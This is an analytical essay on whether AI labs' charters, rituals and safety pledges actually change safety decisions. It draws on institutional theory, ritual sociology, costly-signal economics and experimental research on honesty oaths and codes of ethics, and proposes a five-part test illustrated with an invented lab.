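# Do rituals, charters and pledges inside AI labs change safety decisions?

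## What symbolic commitments are and how they might affect decisions

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) express what they stand for through charters, mission statements, public safety pledges, slogans on clothing and ceremonies. It is an open question whether any of these change the companies' later decisions about safety. Their main effect may be to help the companies recruit staff and win the trust of outsiders.

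The practices range from rituals to written policies. At a company retreat, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy that represented a dangerous AI. The ritual gave those who watched no specific duties. In September 2023, Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models. Outsiders can at least compare the text of a written policy with what the company does.

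The three companies that matter most are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging the London company DeepMind with one of its own research groups. All three compete for the same customers and researchers.

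Their charters, slogans, pledges and ceremonies are *symbolic commitments*: public or internal statements, objects or ceremonies that express what an organisation stands for and that no outside body enforces when the organisation makes them. The last condition keeps laws and contracts out. If a regulator can fine a lab for releasing a model, nobody needs a theory of symbols to explain why the lab holds it back. (Some voluntary commitments do turn into law later, which is why the condition applies to the moment of making.)

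A *ritual* is a repeated or staged group act performed for what it expresses, not what it produces. A *mission artifact* is a text or object that expresses an organization's mission, such as a charter, a plaque or a slogan on merchandise. A *pledge* is a promise about future conduct. Many pledges have a *trigger*, the condition under which the pledge requires its maker to act. For instance, a lab might promise to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a set score on a test of dangerous abilities.

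Such commitments might influence *safety decisions*, which are choices about training, release, safeguards, resources or permitted uses that affect the risk an AI system poses. Postponing a launch is a safety decision, and so is giving a safety team less computing power than it expected, but issuing another statement about safety is not.

Sociologists and economists have argued for decades about how symbols relate to conduct, mostly in schools, hospitals and large corporations. Their theories differ most sharply on hard cases, such as when an AI lab has finished a model and a rival is about to launch, but a published commitment gives the lab a reason to wait.

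### Safety policy as ceremony

The most pessimistic prediction comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). The article starts from a puzzle about formal structure, meaning an organisation's offices, departments and programmes, and the goals and policies that tie them together. The usual explanation was that organisations have formal structures because these coordinate work efficiently. But researchers who watched organisations closely kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspection too vague to coordinate much.

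Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations copy structures from the society around them. The law, the professions, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence all include notions of what a proper organisation has. They called these notions myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking how they affect results, not that they are false. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains *legitimacy*, the belief of outsiders or staff that its conduct is proper and deserves support. Legitimacy brings loans and donations and improves the organisation's chance of survival. Safety is one of the article's examples. As safety and pollution became public issues, organisations added programmes and professionals to deal with them, and accountants assigned a value to safety departments whether or not anyone could measure what they contributed.

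When the adopted structure interferes with the work, strict enforcement would slow everything down, and close inspection would only put the inconsistency on record. Organisations therefore allow a gap between what they formally adopt and what they do, which is called *decoupling*. Meyer and Rowan described how people keep the gap open. Managers hand activities to professionals and do not look too closely. Goals stay vague, or a category stands in for a result (hospitals treat patients, whether or not they cure them). Inspection becomes a ceremony, and figures on performance go missing. Insiders and outsiders then sustain what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith", partly by overlooking whatever does not fit.

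In the hard case, then, the lab launches but keeps its commitment, because having one still helps it win trust. It interprets an ambiguous clause loosely, holds a review that has no real power to stop the launch, or promises a stronger policy next year. Meyer and Rowan list promised reform as a partial solution, but warn that it makes the present arrangements look illegitimate. One would also expect rival labs to have similar-looking safety documents but rather different practices.

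Meyer and Rowan thought the degree of decoupling varies between organisations. Where customers can easily judge the output, survival depends on efficiency, and formal structure stays close to the work. Where methods are uncertain and output is hard to appraise, as in schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units, survival depends more on trust, and decoupling is more likely. An AI lab seems to fit both descriptions. Customers can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but they cannot check whether the lab has lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and the lab itself may not know. If the theory is right, a lab's practice will follow its formal rules more closely in product work than in safety, even with the same people in charge of both.

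The 1977 article illustrates its argument but doesn't test it. Later researchers did find the pattern in business. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed large American corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing companies to show that they had their managers under control. One way to show this was to adopt a programme to buy back the company's own shares. Some firms that adopted one went on to buy the shares, but others bought few or none.

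A gap between policy and practice does not prove that anyone meant to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews for *Faking it or muddling through*, and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without coordinating, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes arose without anyone planning it. A lab whose policy staff and product staff rarely talk could break a pledge that both groups sincerely support.

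A safety policy can fail even when everyone follows it. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that the familiar picture of decoupling, in which practice departs from policy, obscures a more common and more consequential kind. In *means-ends decoupling*, an organisation carries out a policy faithfully, but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose. They attributed its rise to growing demands for transparency and accountability, which push organisations to do what they have announced even when nobody knows whether it works. They expected these organisations to develop more complex internal structures, reform endlessly, and divert resources from their core goals.

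Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both kinds of gap among charities around San Francisco. They drew a random sample of 200 and interviewed the leaders on topics including strategic planning, a business practice that funders had been urging on the sector. Ninety-three of the charities had a plan or were writing their first. In some, planning remained symbolic because they lacked the will or the capacity to carry it out. Others planned routinely, but the planning had little connection to the charity's purpose. About half of these organisations had budgets under $200,000, and the evidence is what their own leaders told interviewers, so the study can't be used to estimate a rate for AI labs. It still gives reason not to treat a busy, fully staffed procedure as proof of effect.

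With this kind of decoupling, by contrast, the hard case is a lab that runs every evaluation in its policy, writes a long report, meets its own conditions and launches on time. The lab has broken no promise, but it is uncertain whether those evaluations measure the danger the policy is about. An outsider cannot settle that question by comparing the policy with the lab's conduct. Answering it requires independent knowledge of what reduces the risk, which is scarce for advanced AI.

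### Values and shared ritual

In both of these accounts, an organisation's commitments are largely for outsiders to see. Philip Selznick, an American sociologist of the previous generation, thought that values could become part of the organisation itself. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) takes a definition from Selznick's 1957 book on leadership, in which to institutionalise is "to infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". An organisation may begin as a tool for a job, but its members come to value its ways of working in themselves, and outsiders come to expect it to live up to what it represents.

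Selznick thought that an organisation's values depend on what he called "mundane administrative arrangements". As *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) reconstructs his argument, a leader has to state a purpose that includes ideals, build it into the organisation's structures, and then decide and behave in keeping with it. Leaders most often fail at this because they don't notice when a seemingly procedural choice will change what the organisation is, so they make it on procedural grounds.

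Selznick's best-known case is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress chartered in 1933 to build electric and navigation works in a poor river basin in the American South. The authority decided to run its agricultural programme through local agencies. This won it powerful allies, locally and in Washington, whose support allowed it to survive long enough to develop its electricity business. But although nobody had voted to abandon its founding ideals, the authority ended up defending the interests of relatively prosperous farmers and opposing conservation policies it had started out to promote.

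On Selznick's view, what a lab does in the hard case depends on what it did in the years before. If it has built safety into whom it hires, who can block a launch and what it rewards, its people will accept some losses in order to wait, and many will feel that launching would betray the lab's purpose. If it has a charter but none of these practices, they will launch. The theory also suggests looking for erosion in deals over money or computing power that seemed merely operational when the lab signed them, more than in open arguments about safety.

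Rituals work differently. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, drew on other people's reports of Aboriginal Australian ceremonies to argue that gathering to chant and move together excites people more than any of them would be alone. They then attach this feeling to the emblem at the centre of the event. Durkheim compared the emblem to a flag, which a soldier will die to recover even though the fate of the country does not depend on it.

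The American sociologist Randall Collins, in *Interaction Ritual Chains*, turned this idea into a model with four ingredients. People are physically together, a boundary separates participants from outsiders, everyone attends to the same thing and knows that the others do, and they share a mood. The shared attention and mood strengthen each other. If the ritual succeeds, participants leave with a feeling of membership, symbols they treat as sacred, and confidence and initiative, which Collins calls emotional energy. They also acquire a sense of right and wrong centred on the group. They defend its symbols against outsiders and, according to Collins, even more fiercely against renegade insiders.

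A formal ritual can still fail. When attention wanders or participants feel little, they call the ritual empty, and it leaves them flat, bored or keen to get away. Forced enthusiasm is worse because it drains the people who have to supply it. Collins also hypothesized that text on a screen would have little effect by itself, since readers do not share a rhythm or see one another's faces. The effects of rituals also fade. Collins cites research finding that a considerable proportion of evangelical Christians who were born again at large, intense meetings had dropped out of religious life within a year. By this model, one dramatic evening at a company retreat is unlikely to change a launch decision 18 months later unless something keeps renewing the feeling.

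A bigger difficulty is that nothing in the model makes solidarity favour caution. One of Collins's examples of a successful ritual is a New Year party where the guests mostly make meaningless noises in each other's faces. A lab could build the same feeling around preventing a catastrophe, beating a rival, or creating the most capable system in history. Confidence and initiative suit a launch at least as well as a delay. For the hard case, the theory predicts that a group with strong rituals will act with more unity and that anyone who objects will suffer more for it. The objector would be someone who wants to ship if the group holds caution sacred, but a safety researcher if it holds getting there first sacred.

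### Costly signals and aspirational talk

Economists start from the outsider's problem. A customer, a recruit or a government cannot see whether a lab is sincere about safety, and a sincere lab and an insincere one can publish the same sentence. A *costly signal* is an act that is informative because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. Let $B$ be what a lab gains when people believe that it is careful, $c_s$ what the act costs a sincere lab, and $c_i$ what it costs an insincere one. The act separates the two when

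$c_s \le B < c_i$

so that the sincere lab finds the act worth its price and the insincere lab does not. A slogan costs next to nothing for either, so both adopt it, and outsiders learn nothing. A binding promise to wait whenever a safety test goes badly is another matter. The sincere lab would have waited in many of those cases anyway, so the promise costs it less.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab is sincere, and that 90 per cent of sincere labs would make the binding promise, compared with 30 per cent of insincere ones. Seeing the promise should raise the outsider's estimate to 75 per cent (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)), while seeing a slogan that every lab would print should leave it at 50 per cent.

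Commercial pressure undermines the separation because it raises $c_s$ too. When a rival launches, every lab loses more by waiting, and once $c_s$ exceeds $B$, even a sincere lab has a reason to drop or rewrite the promise. Demanding commitments should therefore be rare and weaken as competition increases, while undemanding ones should stay the same.

A commitment can tell outsiders something true about a lab without changing any of the lab's decisions. If it is a perfect signal, only labs that would have waited anyway will make it. A promise can change a lab's conduct only if breaking it would lose the lab something it would otherwise have kept, such as staff who resign over the breach or customers who leave.

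The most hopeful theory is that a gap between a company's words and its actions can stimulate improvement. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued this in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, which is about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the social and environmental good that companies profess to do. They use *aspirational talk* to mean an organisation's descriptions of itself that its current practices cannot yet match.

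A later article, *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021), explains how talk might change practice. It starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that to say something is often to do something. A company that publicly promises to be carbon neutral by 2030 has committed itself, whatever its managers privately intend, and what follows depends on how other people respond to the promise. Audiences can treat even a vague statement as a promise, and managers who expect to answer for their words come to feel bound by them. Colleagues let people talk freely while they are still exploring an idea, but tolerance for loose talk runs out once an aspiration is official and its deadline gets closer. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" did not commit the oil company to anything definite, yet critics parodied it and used it to press BP to phase out fossil fuels.

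The same article makes clear that none of this is automatic. Managers often keep an aspiration vague on purpose, so that nobody withdraws and almost any later conduct fits it, but the vagueness can also make people cynical. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) narrows the hopeful claim further. Managers who persuade themselves with rhetoric that contradicts current practice may at first draw useful scrutiny from their staff. If the managers simply carry on, the tension leads staff to disengage. A better outcome requires agonistic rhetoric, which is talk that leaves room for open dispute. All three works are conceptual, and none measures how often talk changes practice.

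This theory is compatible with a launch by the lab in the hard case, because it treats the gap between commitment and conduct as a stage that can later close. In this account, staff quote the commitment in meetings, journalists quote it in print, and the people who want to wait are in a stronger position at the next launch. Sociologists call it *recoupling* when a policy that an organisation adopted for show later begins to govern practice. But on the day of the launch, aspiration and mere ceremony look alike. Only later conduct can distinguish them, and a defender of the lab can always ask for more time. A fair assessment therefore has to establish what the lab committed to, by when, and whether the gap then narrowed.

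### A five-part test

With a little effort, a supporter of any of these theories can explain any episode after the fact. A lab that waited was living its values, or was buying trust at a moment when trust was cheap. Getting evidence out of a real case takes questions that stay the same whatever the answer turns out to be. These five do most of the work:

1. Was the commitment specific beforehand?
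2. Did its trigger occur?
3. Did compliance cost something?
4. Did the deciders invoke it at the time?
5. Is there reason to think the decision would otherwise have gone differently?

Specificity comes first because a lab can square almost any launch with a promise to develop AI responsibly. The trigger matters because a commitment that has never come due is untested, and a lab deserves neither credit for keeping it nor blame for breaking it. As for cost, when waiting is free, a lab with deep values and a lab with a purely ceremonial policy will both wait, and an observer cannot tell which is which. (Where a lab broke its commitment, the matching question is what keeping it would have cost.)

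Answering the fourth question requires records from the time, such as minutes, messages, or testimony about who said what before the decision. Later press releases are poor evidence because, as Christensen and colleagues note, a company may be "talking its walk", describing things already under way as though they followed from its principles.

If the answer to all five questions is yes, that is good evidence that the commitment changed a decision. If the commitment was specific, the time came to act on it, and keeping it meant giving up something significant, but the lab went ahead anyway, that is good evidence of decoupling. Other combinations of answers support weaker conclusions.

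An invented lab, Larkfield, illustrates the questions. In January it publishes a pledge not to release any model that scores above 60 per cent on a named test of how much a model can help someone make dangerous pathogens, until the safeguards stop 95 per cent of outside testers' attempts to get round them. In September a new model scores 68 per cent, and its safeguards stop 88 per cent of attempts. A rival launches the same week. Larkfield delays the release by seven weeks to repair the safeguards and loses a $40 million contract. According to notes of the meeting where Larkfield decided to wait, the head of policy read the clause aloud, and the chief executive replied that the company had published it and would keep to it.

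Four of the questions are easy to answer. The pledge had numbers in it, the model crossed the threshold, the delay cost $40 million, and the people in the room cited the clause before they decided. The fifth, whether Larkfield would have delayed without the pledge, is still open. Perhaps the test result frightened the chief executive, who would have waited anyway and cited the clause because it ended the argument. Perhaps Larkfield's largest customer had privately refused to take the model as it was. A plan for a September launch, written after the test result but before anyone mentioned the pledge, would help answer the question. Evidence that Larkfield had released an earlier model with similar results before it had a pledge would help almost as much.

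Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If the model had scored 55 per cent, a smooth September launch would be no evidence about the pledge either way. If the January text had promised only to take biological risks seriously, Larkfield could have kept its word by either waiting or launching. If Larkfield had seen early scores in August and quietly raised the threshold to 70 per cent, the model would, on paper, never have reached it. An assessor should still hold the lab to the January text, because otherwise any lab could pass by editing its promises in time.

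The test leans towards scepticism because it can miss one kind of influence. If a charter works as Selznick described, through the people a lab hires and the options that occur to them, nobody needs to cite it in the meeting. The answer to the fourth question will then be no, even though the charter influenced the decision. That answer means nobody has shown an influence, but it doesn't rule one out.

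The fifth part is hardest because of the *selection effect*, a correlation that arises because the organisations or people who commit already differed from those who did not. In a hypothetical group of ten labs, five have cautious leaders and five do not. Four of the cautious five make a safety pledge, and so does one of the others. If pledges have no effect, and cautious leaders delay a risky launch 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, the labs with a pledge will still delay 68 per cent of the time and those without one 32 per cent. An observer who knew only which labs had pledged would wrongly attribute the 36-point difference to the pledges.

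The same sorting happens inside a single lab. People who worry about AI are more likely to join a company with a solemn charter, attend its ceremonies and draft its pledges, and they may write those pledges around what they already plan to do. Comparing one lab before and after a pledge removes the differences between labs but introduces differences over time. Models become more capable over the same months, which gives staff more reason to hesitate with or without a pledge.

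The clean remedy is to assign the commitment at random, so that those who make it and those who don't start out alike on average. Researchers can't randomly assign charters to AI labs, but they can randomly assign oaths, codes and rituals to individuals and small groups.

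## Experiments on oaths, codes of ethics and group rituals

Researchers who assign oaths or codes at random can only study minor choices. Participants typically report how many puzzles they solved, with a few pence or dollars at stake, or tick a box to say what they would do in an imaginary job.

### Twenty-one ways to promise honesty

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment of this kind, a *megastudy*, which tests many interventions on one population with the same measure of success. For the study, 44 researchers proposed 98 ways to make people more honest and voted to keep 20, each a differently worded oath. The team added a plain oath, "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", and a control group that took no oath. They then recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an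 online game about paying tax.

Players sorted numbers into odd and even over four rounds, with 30 seconds for each round, and earned a penny for every second they had left. They then typed in what they had earned. The researchers taxed the reported amount at 35 per cent, gave the tax to the Red Cross, and paid each player

$\text{bonus} = \text{actual income} - 0.35 \times \text{reported income}$

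The researchers measured honesty by tax compliance, the share of actual income that a player reported. They knew each player's actual income but did not punish false reports. The average player earned 49 pence and could gain 17 pence by reporting no income.

In the control group, average compliance was 82.3 per cent, and 31 per cent of players under-reported. Across all the oaths, compliance was 86.2 per cent, 3.9 points higher. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that 10 of the 21 oaths had raised compliance significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 points. (These estimates come from a statistical model, so they differ a little from the gaps between the raw averages in the table.)

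| Oath | Average compliance (%) | Players who under-reported (%) | Tax lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3 | 31.3 | 21.9 |
| Plain oath | 85.0 | 27.5 | 18.1 |
| Plain oath, but about "reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7 | 18.5 | 11.6 |
| Adds that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4 | 21.5 | 12.0 |
| Adds that dishonest reports take money from the Red Cross | 88.5 | 22.2 | 13.0 |
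| Adds "I am an honest person" | 84.7 | 27.8 | 17.9 |
| Swears "upon my honor" | 84.5 | 28.1 | 18.5 |
| Adds "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7 | 28.8 | 21.2 |

The best oath named the act that the player was about to perform, and it cut the tax lost by almost half. Other successful oaths stated a rule, defined dishonesty as fraud or spelled out who would lose. Appeals to honour, character, trust and empathy did little. These results give less support to mission statements, which tend to be about character and trust, than to pledges that say exactly what a lab will do and when.

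The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. None of the 20 elaborated oaths did significantly better than the plain one after correction for multiple comparisons, and the plain oath was not among the ten that significantly beat no oath at all. The best of the 21 oaths also probably ranked first partly by luck. When Zickfeld and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimate for that oath fell from 8.5 points to 7.4.

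The oaths also told players the rules, such as that misreporting was forbidden. The experiment had no group that read the same sentences without promising anything, so it cannot separate the effect of promising from the effect of stating the rules clearly. If clarity explains the result, an internal rulebook would serve an AI lab as well as a solemn public pledge.

Half of the players who took an oath did so before the sorting task and half just before they reported their income. Average compliance was 85.0 per cent in the early group and 87.4 per cent in the late one. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of less than about five points as too small to matter. The sorting task lasted two minutes at most, but a lab's pledge has to work for years. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box made almost no difference on average, but it strengthened the best oath, which raised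 compliance by 12.6 points when players retyped it and by 5.0 when they ticked a box.

Several groups predicted the results before seeing them, and none picked the most effective oath. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.07 for the researchers who had helped design the study, 0.17 for outside behavioural scientists, and 0.18 for both laypeople and finance workers. With only 21 oaths, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. The scientists were much better at judging the general size of the effects. Those on the project were off by 3.5 points on average and those outside it by 4.0, compared with 8.8 for laypeople and 8.3 for finance workers. Expertise therefore helped people estimate roughly how much oaths do, but not which oath to use. The executives and policy staff who word a lab's commitments have no obvious reason to be better at predicting which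 wording will work.

Earlier studies had suggested larger effects. A meta-analysis of 124 results put the average effect of honesty oaths, pledges and honour codes at 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.27 times the typical spread between individuals. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered this to as little as 0.14. The megastudy's average effect was smaller still, at 0.09, but it came from a sentence that costs nothing to print, among people who were mostly honest already.

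### A code of ethics for software developers

An oath is a promise someone makes personally, while a company's charter is more like a professional code, which somebody else wrote and employees may not have read. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The ACM describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions.

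Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Many of the scenarios came from questions programmers had posted online about issues such as collecting users' data, cutting corners on code or being honest with a customer.

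The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. They tracked whether the students opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page. Excluding the two students who did neither did not change the results.

It would be easy to conclude that codes don't work, but the study was too small to support that. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, known as Dieselgate, in which the company's cars ran software that reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 27 of the 49 who had seen the code chose option B, refusing to build such software, as did 32 of the 56 who had not. (Option B has to be the refusal. Nineteen students later recalled the scandal and none of them was willing to build the software, but only 16 students chose anything other than B.) The difference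 is

$\frac{27}{49} - \frac{32}{56} = 0.551 - 0.571 = -0.020$

or about 2 points in the wrong direction. Its standard error is

$\sqrt{\frac{0.551 \times 0.449}{49} + \frac{0.571 \times 0.429}{56}} \approx 0.097$

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 points either way, from −21 to +17. The best oath in the megastudy reduced the share of people who under-reported by 13 points. An equally large benefit from the ACM code fits inside that interval, and so does serious harm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8.5-point improvement on this vignette, the researchers would have needed about 500 developers in each group.

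Some of the other vignettes left little room for answers to improve. In one, based on an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo, respondents chose whether to download data to a personal drive to work at home. Fifty-nine of the 63 students and 88 of the 105 professionals said they would stay late at the office instead.

Another difficulty is that the comparison group had also read a statement of the company's values, though a vague one. The study therefore tested the effect of a more detailed code, and provides little evidence about having a code versus having nothing. It also measured intentions. People in pilot interviews had been uncomfortable discussing ethical decisions they had faced at work, so McNamara and colleagues used a questionnaire about imaginary ones. A developer who would refuse in a questionnaire might still build the software when a manager asks for it.

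Students who mentioned Dieselgate, however, were less willing to build the cheating software than those who did not (p = .013, meaning that if recall made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 1 in 77 such studies). The researchers suggested that developers might choose better if they could connect their own decisions to famous disasters. That may be right, but the study did not assign students to remember the scandal. Students who follow news about corporate scandals may already care more about ethics, which would be another selection effect. Only one professional mentioned Dieselgate, so the study could not check the pattern among professionals.

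### Moral reminders and signing first

A slogan on a wall or a charter on a website might work simply by reminding people of their values at the right moment. The results of two well-known experiments, which for years seemed to show that such reminders were powerful, have not held up.

In the earlier study, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) asked 229 people to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. The participants then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Some kept the worksheet and reported their own score, so they could cheat. Among them, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who could not cheat solved about 3.1 whichever list they had written. Recalling the commandments seemed to have eliminated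 cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, following a plan that the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis of 19 laboratories, people who could cheat claimed on average 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments than after recalling books. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, far from the original reduction of 1.45. In 2024 the journal that published the original study attached an expression of concern about whether its results could be replicated, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

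The other experiment concerned where people sign a form. Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment on 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Governments worked to apply the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new studies with 5,794 participants, carried out with all five of the original researchers. The new studies, including a direct repeat of the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, found no benefit from signing first.

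The original field experiment relied on odometer readings, which researchers writing on the blog Data Colada later examined. The distances driven between each car's two readings were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none above that, whereas real drivers cluster around moderate distances. The later readings also had no surplus of round numbers, although people who write down large numbers usually round some of them. The bloggers concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but they could not tell from the file who had done it. The journal retracted the paper. A dispute over the first laboratory experiment is still in court. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a forensic report, filed by Harvard, on altered data in that experiment. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, denies fabricating anything. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, as Lee, Mao and Paulus reported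 in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*.

Dan Ariely and Nina Mazar co-wrote both the retracted paper and the oath megastudy, which has dozens of authors, so it is worth checking who handled the megastudy's data. Zickfeld ran the main experiment and managed its data, and the team has made the datasets public.

These failures are consistent with the megastudy, which compared taking an oath with taking none. Kristal and colleagues said they were testing the position of a signature and made no claim about oaths or honour codes in general. But the failures do weaken the idea that a charter works as a reminder. If spending two minutes recalling the Ten Commandments has no visible effect on cheating a few minutes later, a plaque in the lobby probably has little effect as a reminder alone. There is better evidence that making a specific promise about a specific act has an effect.

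### Rituals in work groups

The evidence on rituals is thinner, and much of it concerns other outcomes. Kim, Sezer and colleagues (2021), in *Work group rituals enhance the meaning of work*, studied group activities with three features they considered typical of ritual: physical, psychological and communal. Across studies with 1,099 participants, activities with all three were associated with a stronger sense that work was meaningful than activities with one or none. The researchers then tested whether this sense of meaning predicted what people would do for the group without a reward. They measured this by organisational citizenship behaviour (voluntary effort such as helping colleagues) in two studies and by performance on a brainstorming task in another.

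None of these outcomes involves a choice between the group's interest and someone else's safety. A team that finds its work more meaningful may try harder at whatever it is already doing, including a rushed launch. This is expected under Collins's model, in which solidarity attaches to whatever the group holds sacred.

*When Novel Rituals Lead To Intergroup Bias* (2017), by Hobson, Gino, Norton and Inzlicht, came closer to measuring choices because it used economic games, in which people decide how to treat others when money is at stake. It reported that new rituals could make people favour insiders over outsiders. In an AI lab, the insiders would be colleagues and the outsiders might include rival labs, regulators or critics. Gino co-wrote both ritual papers. After the doubts about the signing study, Gino's co-authors began to record where the data in their joint papers came from. Their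 project covers the work-group paper, in Many Co-Authors' *Living #9*, and the one on intergroup bias. The findings of both papers deserve less weight than the oath results until independent teams repeat them.

Research on oaths gives a further reason to doubt that group feeling alone produces honesty. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty, but commitment to another individual does not affect dishonesty* reports seven studies, with the main result stated in its title. In the megastudy, too, the family of oaths that appealed to community, trust and empathy was the weakest. Zickfeld and colleagues thought this might be because their players were anonymous and had nobody to impress. Colleagues at a retreat are not anonymous, so the experiments don't show whether the same appeals would work there.

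In most experiments on workplace rituals, participants also perform the ritual only once. Real organisations repeat theirs, and according to Collins, repetition sustains the feeling a ritual produces. These studies may therefore underestimate the effect of a weekly ceremony, and they provide almost no evidence on whether a single dramatic evening still matters a year later.

### From private temptations to boardroom decisions

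Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* mentions the Dutch banker's oath, which people in the country's financial industry take about their conduct at work. It is hard to tell whether the oath itself changed behavior, because Dutch law has required bank employees to take it since 2015 and a disciplinary body can punish those who break it. If bankers behaved better afterwards, the penalties might be the reason, or the stricter regulation that followed the financial crisis. Because the whole industry had to swear, there is no comparable group of Dutch bankers who didn't. The oath also falls outside the definition of a symbolic commitment, since an outside body enforces it.

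A cleaner test would give an oath to some bankers and not others, with no new penalties for either group, and then observe their real decisions. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist at the University of Amsterdam who was not involved in the megastudy, told Scientific American that researchers should check how well the effective oaths work across cultures and outside the laboratory before asking policymakers for large trials.

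The most obvious difference between the experiments and an AI lab is the amount of money at stake. The average player in the tax game gave up 17 pence by being honest, while a lab that delays a model may lose customers, staff or its lead over a rival. In terms of the five-part test, compliance in the experiments cost something, but very little. We can't infer that a promise would outweigh $40 million for a company because it outweighs 17 pence for some people.

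The players also knew what honesty required, because the game showed them their true income before they reported it. Executives deciding on a launch may sincerely disagree about whether a test result is alarming, whether the test measured the right thing, or whether the trigger has occurred. Precise wording can settle some of these disputes in advance, but not the scientific ones. Each player was bound by a pledge they had made a few minutes earlier, while a lab's leaders may inherit one that somebody else drafted two years ago for a weaker model.

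Other differences between the experiments and AI labs could make the experiments underestimate the effect of pledges. The players were alone, and no colleague, journalist or customer would ever hear what they had reported. A lab makes its pledges in public, and employees can quote them in meetings or resign over them. If commitments work mainly because other people hold the maker to them, as Christensen and colleagues suggest, experiments on private honesty would underestimate public pledges. They would still be a fair guide to internal slogans that nobody outside the lab sees.

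*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment in which future managers could sign an oath to tell the truth before playing a game. In the game, one player sends a message to another and can gain by lying. With the oath, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 per cent, although the evidence for this overall drop was weak (p = .070, on a test that looked only for a reduction). The result most relevant to executives may be that the oath's effect depended on who benefited from the lie. The oath more than halved selfish lies, which enriched the sender at the receiver's expense, but had much less effect on lies that left both players better off.

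Executives who break a safety pledge may believe that a cautious company has to stay at the front to have any influence, or that people will benefit from having the model sooner. Few are likely to think they are cheating the public for their own gain. To an executive with either belief, breaking the pledge resembles a lie that helps everyone, which is the kind of lie the oath did least to prevent.

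## Statistical studies of company values, codes and voluntary programmes

Studies of real companies cover decisions with stakes that the experiments lack. For example, a chemical company may have to replace expensive equipment to cut its pollution. But companies choose their own values, codes and voluntary programmes, so much of the work in these studies is separating the effect of a commitment from existing differences between the companies that made it and those that didn't.

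### Values on company websites

Between June and October 2011, researchers read the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American corporations, and listed the values each professed. The resulting article, *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), concludes that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant" to how well a company performs.

About 85 per cent of the companies advertised at least one value. Guiso and colleagues sorted the 50 most common values into nine groups, counting honesty, accountability and fairness as integrity. Innovation appeared on 80 per cent of the websites, and integrity and respect on 70 per cent each. The average company advertised values from four of the nine groups, and 12 companies advertised values from all nine.

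The researchers then checked whether companies that advertised integrity, or values in general, did better on four measures: return on sales, customer satisfaction, the frequency of class-action lawsuits, and Tobin's q. Tobin's q compares what investors think a company is worth with the recorded value of its assets. The only relationship they found was that companies advertising integrity had higher customer satisfaction. Guiso and colleagues suggested that companies may write these pages mainly for customers, and that many of the values are cheap talk, since a company can easily claim integrity on its website.

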